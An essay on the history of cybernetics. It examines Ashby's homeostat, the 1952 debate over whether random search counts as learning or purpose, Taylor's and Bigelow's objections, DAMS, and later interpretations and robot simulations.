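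Systematic search has a further advantage when the searcher knows something about where solutions lie, because he can choose the order accordingly. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* illustrates this with a board on which forty black squares are the solutions. If they are scattered without a pattern, a searcher needs about 3.6 trials. If he knows that they lie in chequered blocks, he can infer from two white squares in a row that he is in an empty block and jump four squares, so he needs no more than about 2.4 trials. Ashby pointed out that chess offers less help of this kind than most problems, because moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of a position, so a searcher cannot assume that the neighbours of a good position are also good.

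Ashby (1953) noted in *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* that the cortex can benefit from constraint in the environment, meaning some regularity that narrows the possibilities, but that without it the cortex can do nothing better than search at random. This is close to what Bigelow had wanted him to admit. A year later, however, Ashby entered the phrase "random is more general" in *Searching*, a page of his journal index, so he had not given up on random search.

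A program that the American engineer Arthur Samuel described in 1959 supports both men's positions. It played draughts, scored positions by sixteen features from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied, and adjusted the features' weights as it played. When a feature repeatedly proved uninformative, the program replaced it with the next one on the list, not one chosen at random. Samuel reported that the program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. It could also calculate more accurately than Samuel, so it did not meet Ashby's restriction on looking ahead. Samuel conceded that the program should ideally invent its own features, but he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so.

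## Whether the homeostat has purposes, and whose they are

The homeostat found its own wiring, but Ashby decided which needle positions the wiring had to prevent. Similarly, a chess machine may find ways to win that its designer never thought of, but the designer decided that it should try to win. Whether the homeostat has purposes therefore depends on what counts as a purpose and on whether a goal that someone else supplied can belong to the machine.

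### What the speakers said about purpose

In the exchanges that historians have reprinted from the Transactions, the speakers argue about adaptation, learning and information, but nobody asks outright whether the homeostat has purposes. Most of them probably thought that cybernetics had already dealt with purpose. McCulloch wrote for the tenth conference that the meetings had begun chiefly because Wiener and his friends had shown how inverse (negative) feedback applied to goal-directed activity "from steam engines to human societies". People who already accepted that a steam engine could have a goal had little reason to debate whether the homeostat's four electrical units could have one. This is an inference from the speakers' silence, and the editors may have cut remarks on the subject.

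Ashby came close to this question in several remarks but did not connect them. In his opening comparison, he said that it is the "business" of a ship's engineer to keep the needles within their proper limits, which implies that somebody hired the engineer and somebody chose the limits. Malapi-Nelson quotes him as saying that the central position of a homeostat needle "counts arbitrarily as 'optimum'" (p. 97). But in his reply to von Bonin about animals, Ashby said he assumed that the brain works entirely for its own end. Together, these remarks suggest that he regarded a brain's end as its own and the machine's as a convention he had adopted.

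His remark that "right" and "wrong" have no meaning without an environment implies that behavior is correct only in relation to its environment. *Design for a Brain* gives the example of the tongue, no movement of which is wrong in itself, because a movement that would be wrong while the teeth are closing may be right while they are parting. But a complete description of the tongue and teeth only lets us predict what will happen. Biting the tongue is wrong because it harms the animal. Similarly, someone who knows the homeostat's wiring and its environment can calculate where the needles will go, but also needs to know the limits to judge whether that is the right place.

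### The two loops under the 1943 definition

Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed toward a final condition, and teleological if the remaining error controls it. These definitions apply differently to the homeostat's two feedback loops.

The needle loop is teleological when the wiring is stable, because the currents that push a needle back weaken as it approaches the centre. The behaviour is also active, since the valves supply the energy for the return. When the wiring is unstable, the same loop drives the needle outwards. The 1943 paper excludes this kind of feedback from teleology because it adds to the input signals instead of correcting them. So the needles have a goal only with some settings, and an operator can remove the goal by reversing a commutator.

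The uniselector loop is harder to classify. Its relay is no cruder than a thermostat's switch, but the switch acts to reduce the error, whereas a step of the uniselector may reduce it, increase it or leave it unchanged. The 1943 paper uses "random" as a synonym for "purposeless", and a single step of the uniselector is much like the paper's roulette wheel.

The whole series of steps is different, because it ends in a definite condition, with the needles within their limits. An observer may interpret the search as directed to that condition, so it meets the loose definition of purposeful behaviour. It does not clearly meet the stricter definition of teleological behaviour, because the relay starts and stops the search but doesn't steer it. A torpedo that has pursued a ship for a minute is usually closer to it, but a homeostat that has tried nine settings without success, each with an independent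 one in ten chance, still has only a one in ten chance with the next. The 1943 scheme has no class for feedback that only starts and stops a search.

Ashby drew no such line. Asaro writes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that Ashby first called his trial-and-error mechanism a "functional circuit", because it responded to its own success or failure, and later decided it was the same thing as feedback. The rule McCulloch and Pitts proposed supports him, since it requires only a closed circuit and lets the machine's powers of discrimination determine which goal it has. The relay can discriminate only between inside and outside the limits, so on their rule the uniselector loop's goal is a range of positions rather than a point.

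A steady push separates the two goals. Suppose that a unit acts only on itself, with connection value a, and that an experimenter sends an additional constant current through one of its coils. With x in degrees, the needle might follow

x' = a·x + 30

If a is negative, the needle tends towards −30/a, where x' is zero. This position is 30 degrees when a is −1, 37.5 degrees when a is −0.8, and 60 degrees when a is −0.5.

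Suppose the uniselector sets a to −0.5, +0.2, −0.8 and −1, in that order. With a at −0.5, the needle rests in the centre until the experimenter switches on the extra current. It then moves out towards 60 degrees and closes the relay at 45. The uniselector steps to +0.2, which is unstable, and then to −0.8, which brings the needle back to 37.5 degrees. The search ends there, although the needle is still far from the centre.

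The value −0.5 was stable throughout, but the machine replaced it because the needle would have come to rest outside the limits. If the values are random numbers between −1 and +1, half of them are stable, but only those between −1 and about −0.67 keep the needle inside 45 degrees against this push. That is one value in six, so the search takes six trials on average instead of two. The needle loop returns the needle to the centre after a brief push but lets a lasting push hold it off centre. The uniselector loop keeps the needle within its limits in both cases, provided a suitable setting exists.

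### Taylor's objection and the reply

The American philosopher Richard Taylor thought that the 1943 definitions were far too broad. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that the 1943 paper's definition counts a static object as "behaving" if the things around it move. A stone on a river bed would behave because the water flows past it. This is a weak objection by itself, since the stone supplies no energy and the 1943 paper's first division therefore excludes it.

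His other complaints are more serious. The 1943 paper says that a purposeful object reaches a definite "correlation" with another object or event, but does not define the word. Taylor took it to mean some mutual relationship between the two things, and almost any process ends in some relationship to something else. A firework, for example, supplies its own energy and lands on a particular roof, but nobody thinks that landing there was its purpose.

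Taylor also restated negative feedback without mentioning a goal, as a process in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose whatever it is doing. This definition covers a car whose driver has fixed the accelerator so that the car settles at 60 miles an hour on a level road. Air resistance increases when the car speeds up and decreases when it slows down, so the car returns to 60 after a gust of wind. The car behaves actively, but few people would say that 60 is its goal. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

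Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same issue of the journal. They held that science can use the word "purpose" only if people can recognise a purpose from the act, whatever is acting. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do*, reproduces their example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls steered the car instead of a human being.

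An observer can tell the pursuing car from the one with the fixed accelerator by interfering with them. If the man turns a corner, the pursuing car turns too. The other car slows down when it climbs a hill and stays slow until the road levels out, whereas a car with cruise control opens its throttle and recovers most of its speed. The firework also fails such a test, because moving the roof before launch does not change its path. Rosenblueth and Wiener therefore have a fairly good answer to the charge that everything counts as purposeful, though it depends on experiments that the phrase "may be interpreted" does not require.

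The same method answers Taylor's doubt about identifying a goal, at least for the homeostat. At the end of a search, the needles are within their limits and a uniselector is on, say, position 12. An observer who sees only one run cannot tell which of these is the goal. Over many runs from different starting points, the uniselector stops at different positions, but the needles still end up within their limits. The observer can then infer, without asking Ashby what he wanted, that the limits matter to the search.

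Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor had not offered his own conception of purpose. He admitted this and then connected purpose with desire and belief. He understood belief broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about the chair. This is reasonable for people, but it weakens the case against machines. If a belief requires no conscious thought, Taylor needs some other reason to deny that a thermostat has one about the room's temperature.

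### Bigelow and Taylor compared

Bigelow's objections of 1952 resemble Taylor's in form, since both men use an example to show that a definition is too broad. If learning is only changed behaviour after random trials, Bigelow's ball bearing has learned to leave the box, just as Taylor's static object counts as behaving. Bigelow's remark that the homeostat may be a replica of "heaven only knows what" also recalls Taylor's point about tacit human purposes, because the operator decides which units represent the animal. An observer can find the limits by running the machine repeatedly, but can't find out which units represent the animal that way.

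The two men still disagreed about machines. Bigelow readily accepted that Shannon's mouse could learn, and he judged it by what it did in the maze. Taylor, who appealed to desire and belief, would also have asked whether the mouse had them, however well it performed. None of Bigelow's reprinted objections depends on anything hidden inside the machine. He was asking for a better behavioural standard, and it is reasonable to infer that he would have credited a machine with purposes if it met one.

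### Ashby's account of purpose

Ashby begins *Design for a Brain* by granting that living things produce behaviour that people call purposeful, intelligent or adaptive. He says these words are hard to define but refer to "a real characteristic of behaviour". He then refuses to use purpose as an explanation. In his view, an animal acts as it does because its physical and chemical state at that moment allows nothing else, never because the action will benefit it later. Explaining the action by its later benefit would assume what he set out to explain.

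Ashby was comfortable describing behaviour as goal-seeking. A pendulum pushed to either side develops a force back toward the centre. He remarked that a medieval scientist would have said the pendulum seeks the centre, and he saw no harm in that description if it carried no metaphysical implications. His other examples included a thermostat whose temperature follows the setting as an operator changes it, and a radar-guided searchlight that follows a swerving aircraft.

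This is broader than the 1943 paper's account, which would class the pendulum as passive because all its energy comes from the push. It also makes it easy to credit the homeostat with goals, though having goals means little if a pendulum has them too. Ashby was more interested in how a system acquires the right goal-seeking behaviour without anyone arranging it.

Ashby's answer was selection, and in the preface to *Design for a Brain* he describes his work as a theory of the "natural selection" of behaviour-patterns. In a nervous system, stable patterns replace unstable ones because the unstable ones tend to destroy themselves, just as among species the successful replace the unsuccessful because the dead cannot breed. The British Library (2016) traces this idea to 1945, when Ashby noted that he had decided to follow Darwin. It describes both the homeostat's return to equilibrium and the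 adaptation of species as only apparently purposeful. *Design for a Brain* suggests a different emphasis, that the pattern of behaviour is real and only appears to require a cause in the future.

### Wiener's verdict

Wiener gives his opinion of the machine in the second edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954), where he praises Ashby's idea of an "unpurposeful random mechanism which seeks for its own purpose through a process of learning" as one of the great philosophical contributions of the day. The British Library quotes the praise and applies it to ultrastability in general, but Wiener was writing more specifically about purpose.

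Wiener's sentence looks contradictory, since a mechanism that seeks something already seems to have a purpose. He goes on to say that people can build purposes into machines, and that a machine designed to avoid certain kinds of breakdown will usually look for "purposes which it can fulfill". On this reading, the designer specifies what the machine must avoid, and the machine finds a way of behaving that avoids it. Wiener kept the old link between "random" and "unpurposeful" but applied it only to the search, so the behaviour that the search produces could still be as purposeful as a torpedo's.

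### Means, intermediate states and limits

Wiener used the single word "purpose" where at least three things need separate names: the means a machine finds, the intermediate states it comes to maintain, and the limits that define success. A machine might be said to have any of these as its own, and the kitten in front of the fire has all three.

| | Kitten | Homeostat under a steady push |
|---|---|---|
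| Means | Ways of moving near a fire | A connection value of −0.8 |
| Intermediate state | Sitting at a comfortable distance | A needle at 37.5 degrees |
| Limits | The skin temperatures it can bear | 45 degrees on either side |
| Where the limits came from | Natural selection | Ashby |

The means are arguably the homeostat's own. Ashby supplied the list of values, but he did not choose −0.8 and need not have known which value would work. A critic can reply that nothing in the machine chose it either. In an introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), Jeffrey Goldstein attributes the homeostat's reorganization to randomization at an upper level, not to any innate propensity for autonomous change. This is true, but it leaves out the relay. Randomization supplied both +0.2 and −0.8, and the machine kept only −0.8.

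The intermediate state is the best candidate for what Wiener meant by a purpose that the machine seeks for itself. Once the search has ended, the needle returns to 37.5 degrees after every small push, so this position is a goal in the strict 1943 sense. Neither Ashby nor the experimenter specified it, and it depends on the machine's history as well as its design. If −1 had come before −0.8 on the list, the needle would have settled at 30 degrees. Ashby may have had something similar in mind when he entered "Teleology and system's history" in the index to his journal, which is on ashby.info.

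The limits do not belong to the homeostat in that way. If Ashby had set the relay to close at 35 degrees instead of 45, the machine would have rejected −0.8 and gone on to −1. Asaro writes that the goal of such a machine is to keep its essential variables within "a desired range", and the homeostat's range was the one Ashby wanted.

Stability cannot replace the limits, because somebody must first say which states must be preserved. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby treats a cat as an operation on a mouse. He lists the states in which the mouse is alive, and the mouse survives if the cat's action leaves it in one of them. Survival is then the stability of that set of states. But a dead mouse is also very stable, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the live one.

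Ashby returned to the subject in a 1972 paper, "Setting Goals in Cybernetic Systems". Conant (1981), in *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, grouped it with Ashby's papers on information flows. The grouping makes sense because, in Ashby's theory, any choice among possibilities takes information, and a designer has to choose a goal from many possible ones.

The same kind of accounting shows how much Ashby and the machine each contributed to the homeostat. Choosing one limit from 64 whole numbers of degrees takes six bits. A search in which one value in six is acceptable contributes about 2.6 bits to the wiring. After three searches in unrelated environments, the machine has contributed about 7.8 bits, more than Ashby put into the limit. However long it runs, though, it contributes nothing to the limit itself.

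### Crediting a machine with goals

Pitts and McCulloch could reply that it does not matter where the limits came from. Engineers decided that a torpedo should seek ships, but the 1943 paper still calls the torpedo intrinsically purposeful because the goal is part of how it works. The 45-degree limit is likewise part of how the homeostat works. The relay responds to it even when Ashby is absent, and would continue to if he wanted something different. On this view, a goal belongs to whatever it controls, so both the limits and the intermediate states belong to the machine.

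The trouble with this position is that it attributes goals even to very simple devices, such as the float valve in a lavatory cistern, which also works to a built-in limit. Defenders of the homeostat can accept this and say that the cistern has a very simple purpose. The cistern's limit and means are both fixed, whereas the homeostat can replace means that no longer work and settle on goals that nobody specified. That claim would be correct, but much weaker than the claim that the machine is like an animal.

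The doubters could say that the homeostat's purposes are Ashby's, because he set the limits. Bigelow could hardly have used this argument without giving up his claim that a target-seeking torpedo has purposes of its own. The argument would also imply that animals have no purposes of their own, because they did not choose their limits either. On Ashby's view, natural selection fixed those limits, just as it fixed reflexes like coughing by eliminating the animals that could not clear their windpipes. Ashby, unlike natural selection, was a person with purposes, but that did not make the homeostat's purposes his. Pigeon fanciers have bred racing pigeons for generations to return to their lofts, and nobody concludes that only the fancier wants the pigeon to get home.

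A better argument for the doubters is that an animal must stay within its limits to survive, while the homeostat's limits are only a convention. A cat dies if its blood glucose falls too far. A homeostat is undamaged when its needle passes 45 degrees, although Ashby called that position "lethal". Suppose he had reversed the relay, so that the uniselectors stepped while the needles were inside the limits and stopped when they were outside. The machine would then have searched just as persistently for instability, and reaching it would have done no damage. An animal that worked to push its blood glucose out of bounds would die, and natural selection would remove the tendency.

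This is a real difference, but it concerns how Ashby built the homeostat rather than what machines can do. The machines in his 1945 paper broke when their variables went too far. He could have given the homeostat valves that burned out if a needle stayed beyond 45 degrees for a minute, and the version with the reversed relay would then have destroyed itself. Taylor would still have asked whether the machine wanted to survive. Bigelow, who judged machines by their behaviour, could have accepted that the modified machine's limits were its own and still denied this of the homeostat Ashby built. Its needles could stay past their "lethal" limits all night and wear out only the uniselector contacts.

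## Ashby's later answers and how the exchange has been read

Ashby apparently thought his talk had gone well. Malapi-Nelson quotes a journal page on which he called it "highly successful", though the phrase may describe his whole American tour and not just the talk. Ashby's entries on the trip begin on a page that ashby.info dates to 28 March 1952, eight days after the talk, and the site's summary of the page Malapi-Nelson cites lists only the places and people on the tour. Ashby could have been pleased with a tour that included MIT and Bell Laboratories without believing he had persuaded Bigelow.

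Ashby also recorded that Pitts supported him on the definition of E, but this concerned a premise of the talk, not the claim that the homeostat learns. A few pages later, he noted how firmly Bigelow had rejected random search, so he does not seem to have thought he had persuaded Bigelow.

### Memory and forgetting

In the months after the meeting, Ashby worked out a better answer to Young than his remark that the homeostat behaves differently once it has settled. In his journal, he defined memory as "change of resting state" and concluded that a system can have memory only if it contains step-functions and has more than one resting state.

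This definition excludes the marble in the bowl, which always returns to the same place, and includes the homeostat, which can come to rest with its uniselectors in many positions. But the definition would not have answered Bigelow's objection, because it also includes his box, which can rest with the ball inside or outside. A system can have memory in this sense whether or not what it retains is useful.

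Usefulness was the harder problem. In the preface to the first edition of *Design for a Brain*, Ashby wrote that a nervous system tends to adapt better the more it encounters its environment. The homeostat does not improve this way, because its new adaptations can overwrite the old ones. According to Malapi-Nelson, Ashby granted that the machine, with fewer than 400,000 combinations of settings, was too simple to match the higher animals. But more combinations would not have solved this problem, because a machine with a billion settings can overwrite a good one just as easily. In another journal entry of 1952, Ashby wrote that the problem for a system of many separable parts is "to get its forgetting right!"

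### DAMS

Ashby had been trying to build a machine of this kind since well before the conference. Almost two years earlier, he wrote in his journal that he had been thinking about a successor to the homeostat ever since he built it. He called the successor DAMS, for Dispersive and Multistable System. "Multistable" meant that it would have many parts, each able to settle by itself, and "dispersive" meant that different disturbances would act on different parts. A part that had adapted could then keep its setting while the others went on searching.

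The homeostat could not do this because its wires always conduct. In DAMS, Ashby connected parts through neon tubes, which conduct only when the voltage across them passes a threshold. If one valve drives another through a tube with a 70-volt threshold, an output that varies between 40 and 60 volts does not reach the second valve, and either valve can change without disturbing the other. If the output rises to 80 volts, the tube conducts and the two valves act as one system. The tube works like the hall between the two rooms, which passes cold from one to the other only in a hard frost.

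Ashby first tried to design the connections in detail, but the possibilities became too complicated for him to trace from design to performance. He then decided that detailed design contradicted his theory, since such a machine is supposed to find its own organization, and resolved to "join all at random, and trust". When DAMS had ten valves, he admitted he found it "exceedingly difficult to understand". Malapi-Nelson reports that Ashby watched and rebuilt the machine for about two years, and that it never became stable by itself.

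Two entries in Ashby's journal may explain this. A few months before the conference, he concluded that DAMS was too small to show multistability. After the conference, he noted that its neon tubes do not have the same function as the relays in the homeostat. He probably meant that a relay makes the machine change a setting that has failed, whereas a neon tube conducts whenever the voltage is high enough, whether or not the machine is succeeding. The tube can separate two parts, but it cannot make either of them change a failed setting.

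If DAMS was too small, its failure is weak evidence against the theory. The failure still counts against Ashby's confidence that he could leave the design to chance. He continued to make very general claims about stability, writing in a summary in *Design for a Brain* that all isolated systems of the kind he studied go towards states of equilibrium. The online essay *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls this an overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states without settling. DAMS may have been doing something similar, or it may have repeated a cycle too long for Ashby to recognise.

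### Gates and inherited structure

The second edition of *Design for a Brain* (1960) explains how a machine could accumulate adaptations. It divides the step-functions into separate sets and adds a gate that connects a different set in each recurring situation. A set keeps its values while disconnected because nothing can make it step.

The earlier example of two alternating environments shows the difference. Only position 7 of a uniselector is stable in environment A, and only position 12 in B. Suppose a gate connects one uniselector in A and another in B, and both start at position 1.

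| Environment | Steps with one uniselector | Steps with two uniselectors and a gate |
|---|---|---|
| A, first time | 6 | 6 |
| B, first time | 5 | 11 |
| A again | 20 | 0 |
| B again | 5 | 0 |

With the gate, the first two searches take longer, 17 steps instead of 11, but the machine then has nothing to relearn. It passes the test of faster relearning, which the 1952 homeostat fails. It also passes when no single setting suits both environments, so the result does not depend on happening to find a setting that works in both.

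The gate works only if some sign, such as a change in the light, distinguishes the two environments before the machine fails. Without such a sign, the gate could still switch sets after the first error. In a 1954 experiment by Dufort, Guttman and Kimble, rats eventually needed only one error to reverse their choice. The gate's record would then resemble theirs, but it would have this ability from the start, whereas the rats acquired it with practice.

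Ashby therefore had to explain where the gate, and other arrangements he called "ancillary regulations", came from. In his theory, an arrangement that suits its purpose is one of many possible arrangements, so some process must have selected it. He wrote that natural selection is that process in the biological world, and that "There is no other source."

Some arithmetic suggests how much natural selection would have to provide. Suppose ten situations recur and a gate assigns each of them at random to one of ten sets. The gate prevents all interference only if no two situations share a set, and the probability of this is

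10! / 10¹⁰ = 0.00036

or about one in 2,800. An animal could hardly find such a gate by trial and error, because it would have to go through all ten situations at least twice to test each one. With a hundred sets instead of ten, the probability is

(100 × 99 × … × 91) / 100¹⁰ = 0.63

so a random gate would work more often than not. This was the hope behind DAMS, and it also shows why ten valves were too few. An animal with plenty of spare sets would not have to inherit a carefully designed gate, but it would still have to inherit the sets and a gate that responds to the same situation in the same way each time.

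This account modifies Ashby's 1952 answer to Quastler, that he knew of no way except random search. By 1960 his organism still searched at random, but an inherited structure determined which of its connections took part. Malapi-Nelson considers this a serious retreat, because it admits that an organism's internal structure matters and that behaviour alone is not enough. That reading is too strong, since, as Venturelli points out, Ashby had already assumed in the first edition that the brain evolved through natural selection. In the later edition he gives inheritance a larger role and concedes part of what Bigelow wanted, since a system that searches only among the relevant connections is no longer searching blindly through everything.

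Ashby also changed his mind about self-organization. *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947) defended the idea that a determinate machine can reorganize itself. In his 1962 paper, Ashby argued that no machine strictly does so, and that a machine only appears to when a second system coupled to it makes the changes.

### Whether the room came round

Malapi-Nelson gives the most dramatic account of the 1952 discussion. In his view, the critics were resisting the consequences of their own doctrine that machines and animals should both be judged by their behaviour. He writes that they had no answer when Ashby pointed out that the homeostat behaves differently after settling, and that agreement "became suddenly consensual". In his account, the audience then defended the machine among themselves and did not let Ashby formally finish.

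Malapi-Nelson writes that Bigelow held out until Ashby's remark, which is on page 103 of the Transactions. But by Malapi-Nelson's own page references, Bigelow brings up the ball bearing on page 104, after the remark that supposedly silenced him. On page 105 Bigelow asks whether the others consider the homeostat a learning device as it stands, and Pitts says yes. Bigelow says "Surely" on the same page, but about Shannon's mouse, and Malapi-Nelson quotes no similar concession from him about the homeostat.

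Wiesner had earlier offered the mouse as something close to a learning machine. Bigelow replied, "That is the point". He granted that the homeostat finds a solution, but asked why finding one implies learning. The critics had thus introduced the mouse to show what the homeostat lacked, which helps explain why McCulloch used it as his comparison against them. This was good debating, but Bigelow did not have to agree, since the two machines search differently.

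The last remark Malapi-Nelson quotes, on page 106, is Hutchinson's reply to Bateson's comparison with ecological systems: "Yes, definitely it is." This is the best evidence for a change of mind, because Hutchinson had doubted the machine and now accepted a question that described it as learning. But he did not withdraw what he had said about ants. Malapi-Nelson calls these remarks the last interventions, but ashby.info gives the session's final page as 108, and he quotes nothing from the last two pages. It is therefore uncertain who spoke last.

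The five men who had raised doubts were Bigelow, Hutchinson, Young, Quastler and Wiesner. Malapi-Nelson shows only one of them, Hutchinson, later accepting the word "learning" for what the homeostat does. Pitts and McCulloch gave the other favourable answers, and there is no sign that either needed persuading on this question. The order of the remarks is weak evidence in any case, because the editors rearranged the discussion before printing it.

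The charge that the critics betrayed their own doctrine does not fit most of them. Bigelow was the only one of the five who co-wrote the 1943 paper, and Young, Quastler and Wiesner were guests. None of the critics' objections relies on a special property of living matter, so a mechanist could have raised any of them.

Malapi-Nelson's case depends on equating learning with any change of behaviour that follows from coping with a changed environment. He needs this definition because Bigelow had agreed that an animal behaves differently after it has learned something, which does not imply that every change of behaviour is learning. A dropped cup also behaves differently, but it has learned nothing. Malapi-Nelson gets the definition by extending the 1943 paper, which does not define learning.

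He also wonders whether the session helped end cybernetics as a movement. Several important members were absent from the tenth conference, and its editors published the papers without the discussions. But Wiener and von Neumann had left the group before Ashby arrived, so at least part of the decline had other causes.

### Other historians' readings

Jean-Pierre Dupuy reads the session as a conflict within cybernetics. According to Venturelli, Dupuy argues in *The Mechanization of the Mind* (2000) that Ashby's talk contained a contradiction between ideas of control and design and ideas of complexity and self-organization, and he cites the hostile questions about random search as evidence. This reading fits Ashby's later difficulties with DAMS rather well, since he first tried to design that machine and then tried to do without a design. It fits the 1952 dispute less well because, as Venturelli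 notes, Wiener and von Neumann had already discussed complexity and self-organization, so Ashby's ideas were not foreign to the movement. Bigelow's demand for a better criterion of learning also makes sense without that contradiction.

Andrew Pickering, a historian and sociologist of science, places Ashby within British cybernetics in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), which draws heavily on Ashby's journals. For Pickering, the homeostat shows how a system can cope with an environment without having an internal picture of it. On this view, the random search is the most interesting thing about the machine, because it works without any knowledge of what is wrong. This explains why Ashby valued a method that his critics thought wasteful, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to think so. Venturelli, relying on Pickering's research, reports that Ashby had corresponded with Bateson, McCulloch and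 Wiener in the 1940s, so he did not come to New York as a stranger.

Roberto Cordeschi's *The Discovery of the Artificial* (2002) places the homeostat in a longer history of machines built to test theories of behaviour, including the models of conditioned reflexes that American psychologists built in the 1930s. Venturelli also uses what Cordeschi calls the synthetic method, the idea that if a theory of adaptation is correct, it should be possible to build something that adapts as the theory describes. This is close to Venturelli's defence of the homeostat as an existence proof, and it also leaves open Hutchinson's question about real animals.

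Asaro judges the homeostat by its later influence, writing that its model of goal-directed search became central in artificial intelligence. This is true of search in general, but many later programs searched in a way closer to what Bigelow had wanted. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon developed one such program, the General Problem Solver, in the late 1950s. Unlike the homeostat's relay, it guided the search by comparing the present state with the goal and choosing an operation suited to the difference between them.

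Peter Cariani takes an engineer's view in "The Homeostat as Embodiment of Adaptive Control" (2009). He treats the homeostat as a controller that can change its own structure, and so can solve problems its designer has not fully specified. He accepts that Ashby met insurmountable difficulties in building something larger. This account fits the record better than one of either triumph in 1952 or collapse, since the homeostat worked at its own size but the larger DAMS failed.

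Venturelli recommends Steve Heims's *The Cybernetics Group* (1991) as a rich history of the conferences. Heims drew on letters and interviews with members and focused mainly on what the meetings did for the social sciences in postwar America. This evidence helps explain why such different people were arguing in one room, but it cannot settle whether a machine that reaches a stable setting has learned anything.

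### Robots and simulations

Venturelli notes that doubts like those of 1952 about random processes still appear in discussions of adaptive robots. Some later builders have kept Ashby's idea that a system should change itself when a variable leaves its limits, but changed how it searches or the body it controls. Steve Battle's "Ashby's Mobile Homeostat" (2015) applies the idea to a robot that moves. The robot's actions change what its sensors receive, which makes the comparison with Hutchinson's ant more natural. But movement alone does not answer Hutchinson, because he doubted how the machine searched.

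The most relevant experiment is a computer simulation that Ezequiel Di Paolo published in 2000, in a paper on homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field. His simulated robot had two light sensors, two wheels and a small network of artificial nerve cells. When a cell's activity left its normal range, the connections to that cell began to change, and they stopped changing when its activity returned to the range. This is Ashby's second feedback loop, except that the connections changed gradually, according to rules that depended on the activity of the cells they joined, instead of jumping to random values.

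Di Paolo produced these rules with a genetic algorithm, which tests many variants, keeps the better ones and alters them slightly to produce the next generation. He selected robots that approached a series of lights and kept their cells within the normal range. He then swapped the two sensors of some successful robots, a condition the genetic algorithm had never tested, so that a light on the left stimulated the sensor that had been on the right. The robots at first moved away from the light, as expected, but after a long period some began to approach it again.

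This is close to Ashby's reversal of a connection on the homeostat, and the robot meets Young's condition because its way of reacting has changed. The result also supports Bigelow on one point, since it shows that a machine can recover from such a reversal without trying settings in random order. But it supports Ashby's 1960 position too. A robot could also return its cells to their normal range by sitting still in the dark, so having them in that range does not guarantee that it will approach lights. In the successful robots, selection over many generations had linked approaching lights to keeping the cells in range, much as Ashby thought natural selection had supplied the gate.

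The simulation does less to settle whether the machine has goals. Klaus Krippendorff, in a definition on Principia Cybernetica Web, writes that the values a homeostat maintains may be interpreted as a "goal or ideal", and an observer could say the same of Di Paolo's ranges of activity. But in "Organismically-Inspired Robotics" (2003), Di Paolo argued that such a robot still lacks purposes of its own, because its continued existence does not depend on keeping its variables within their limits. He suggested that habits might come closer to such purposes, because a habit can disappear if the robot stops practising it, so the behaviour helps to preserve itself.
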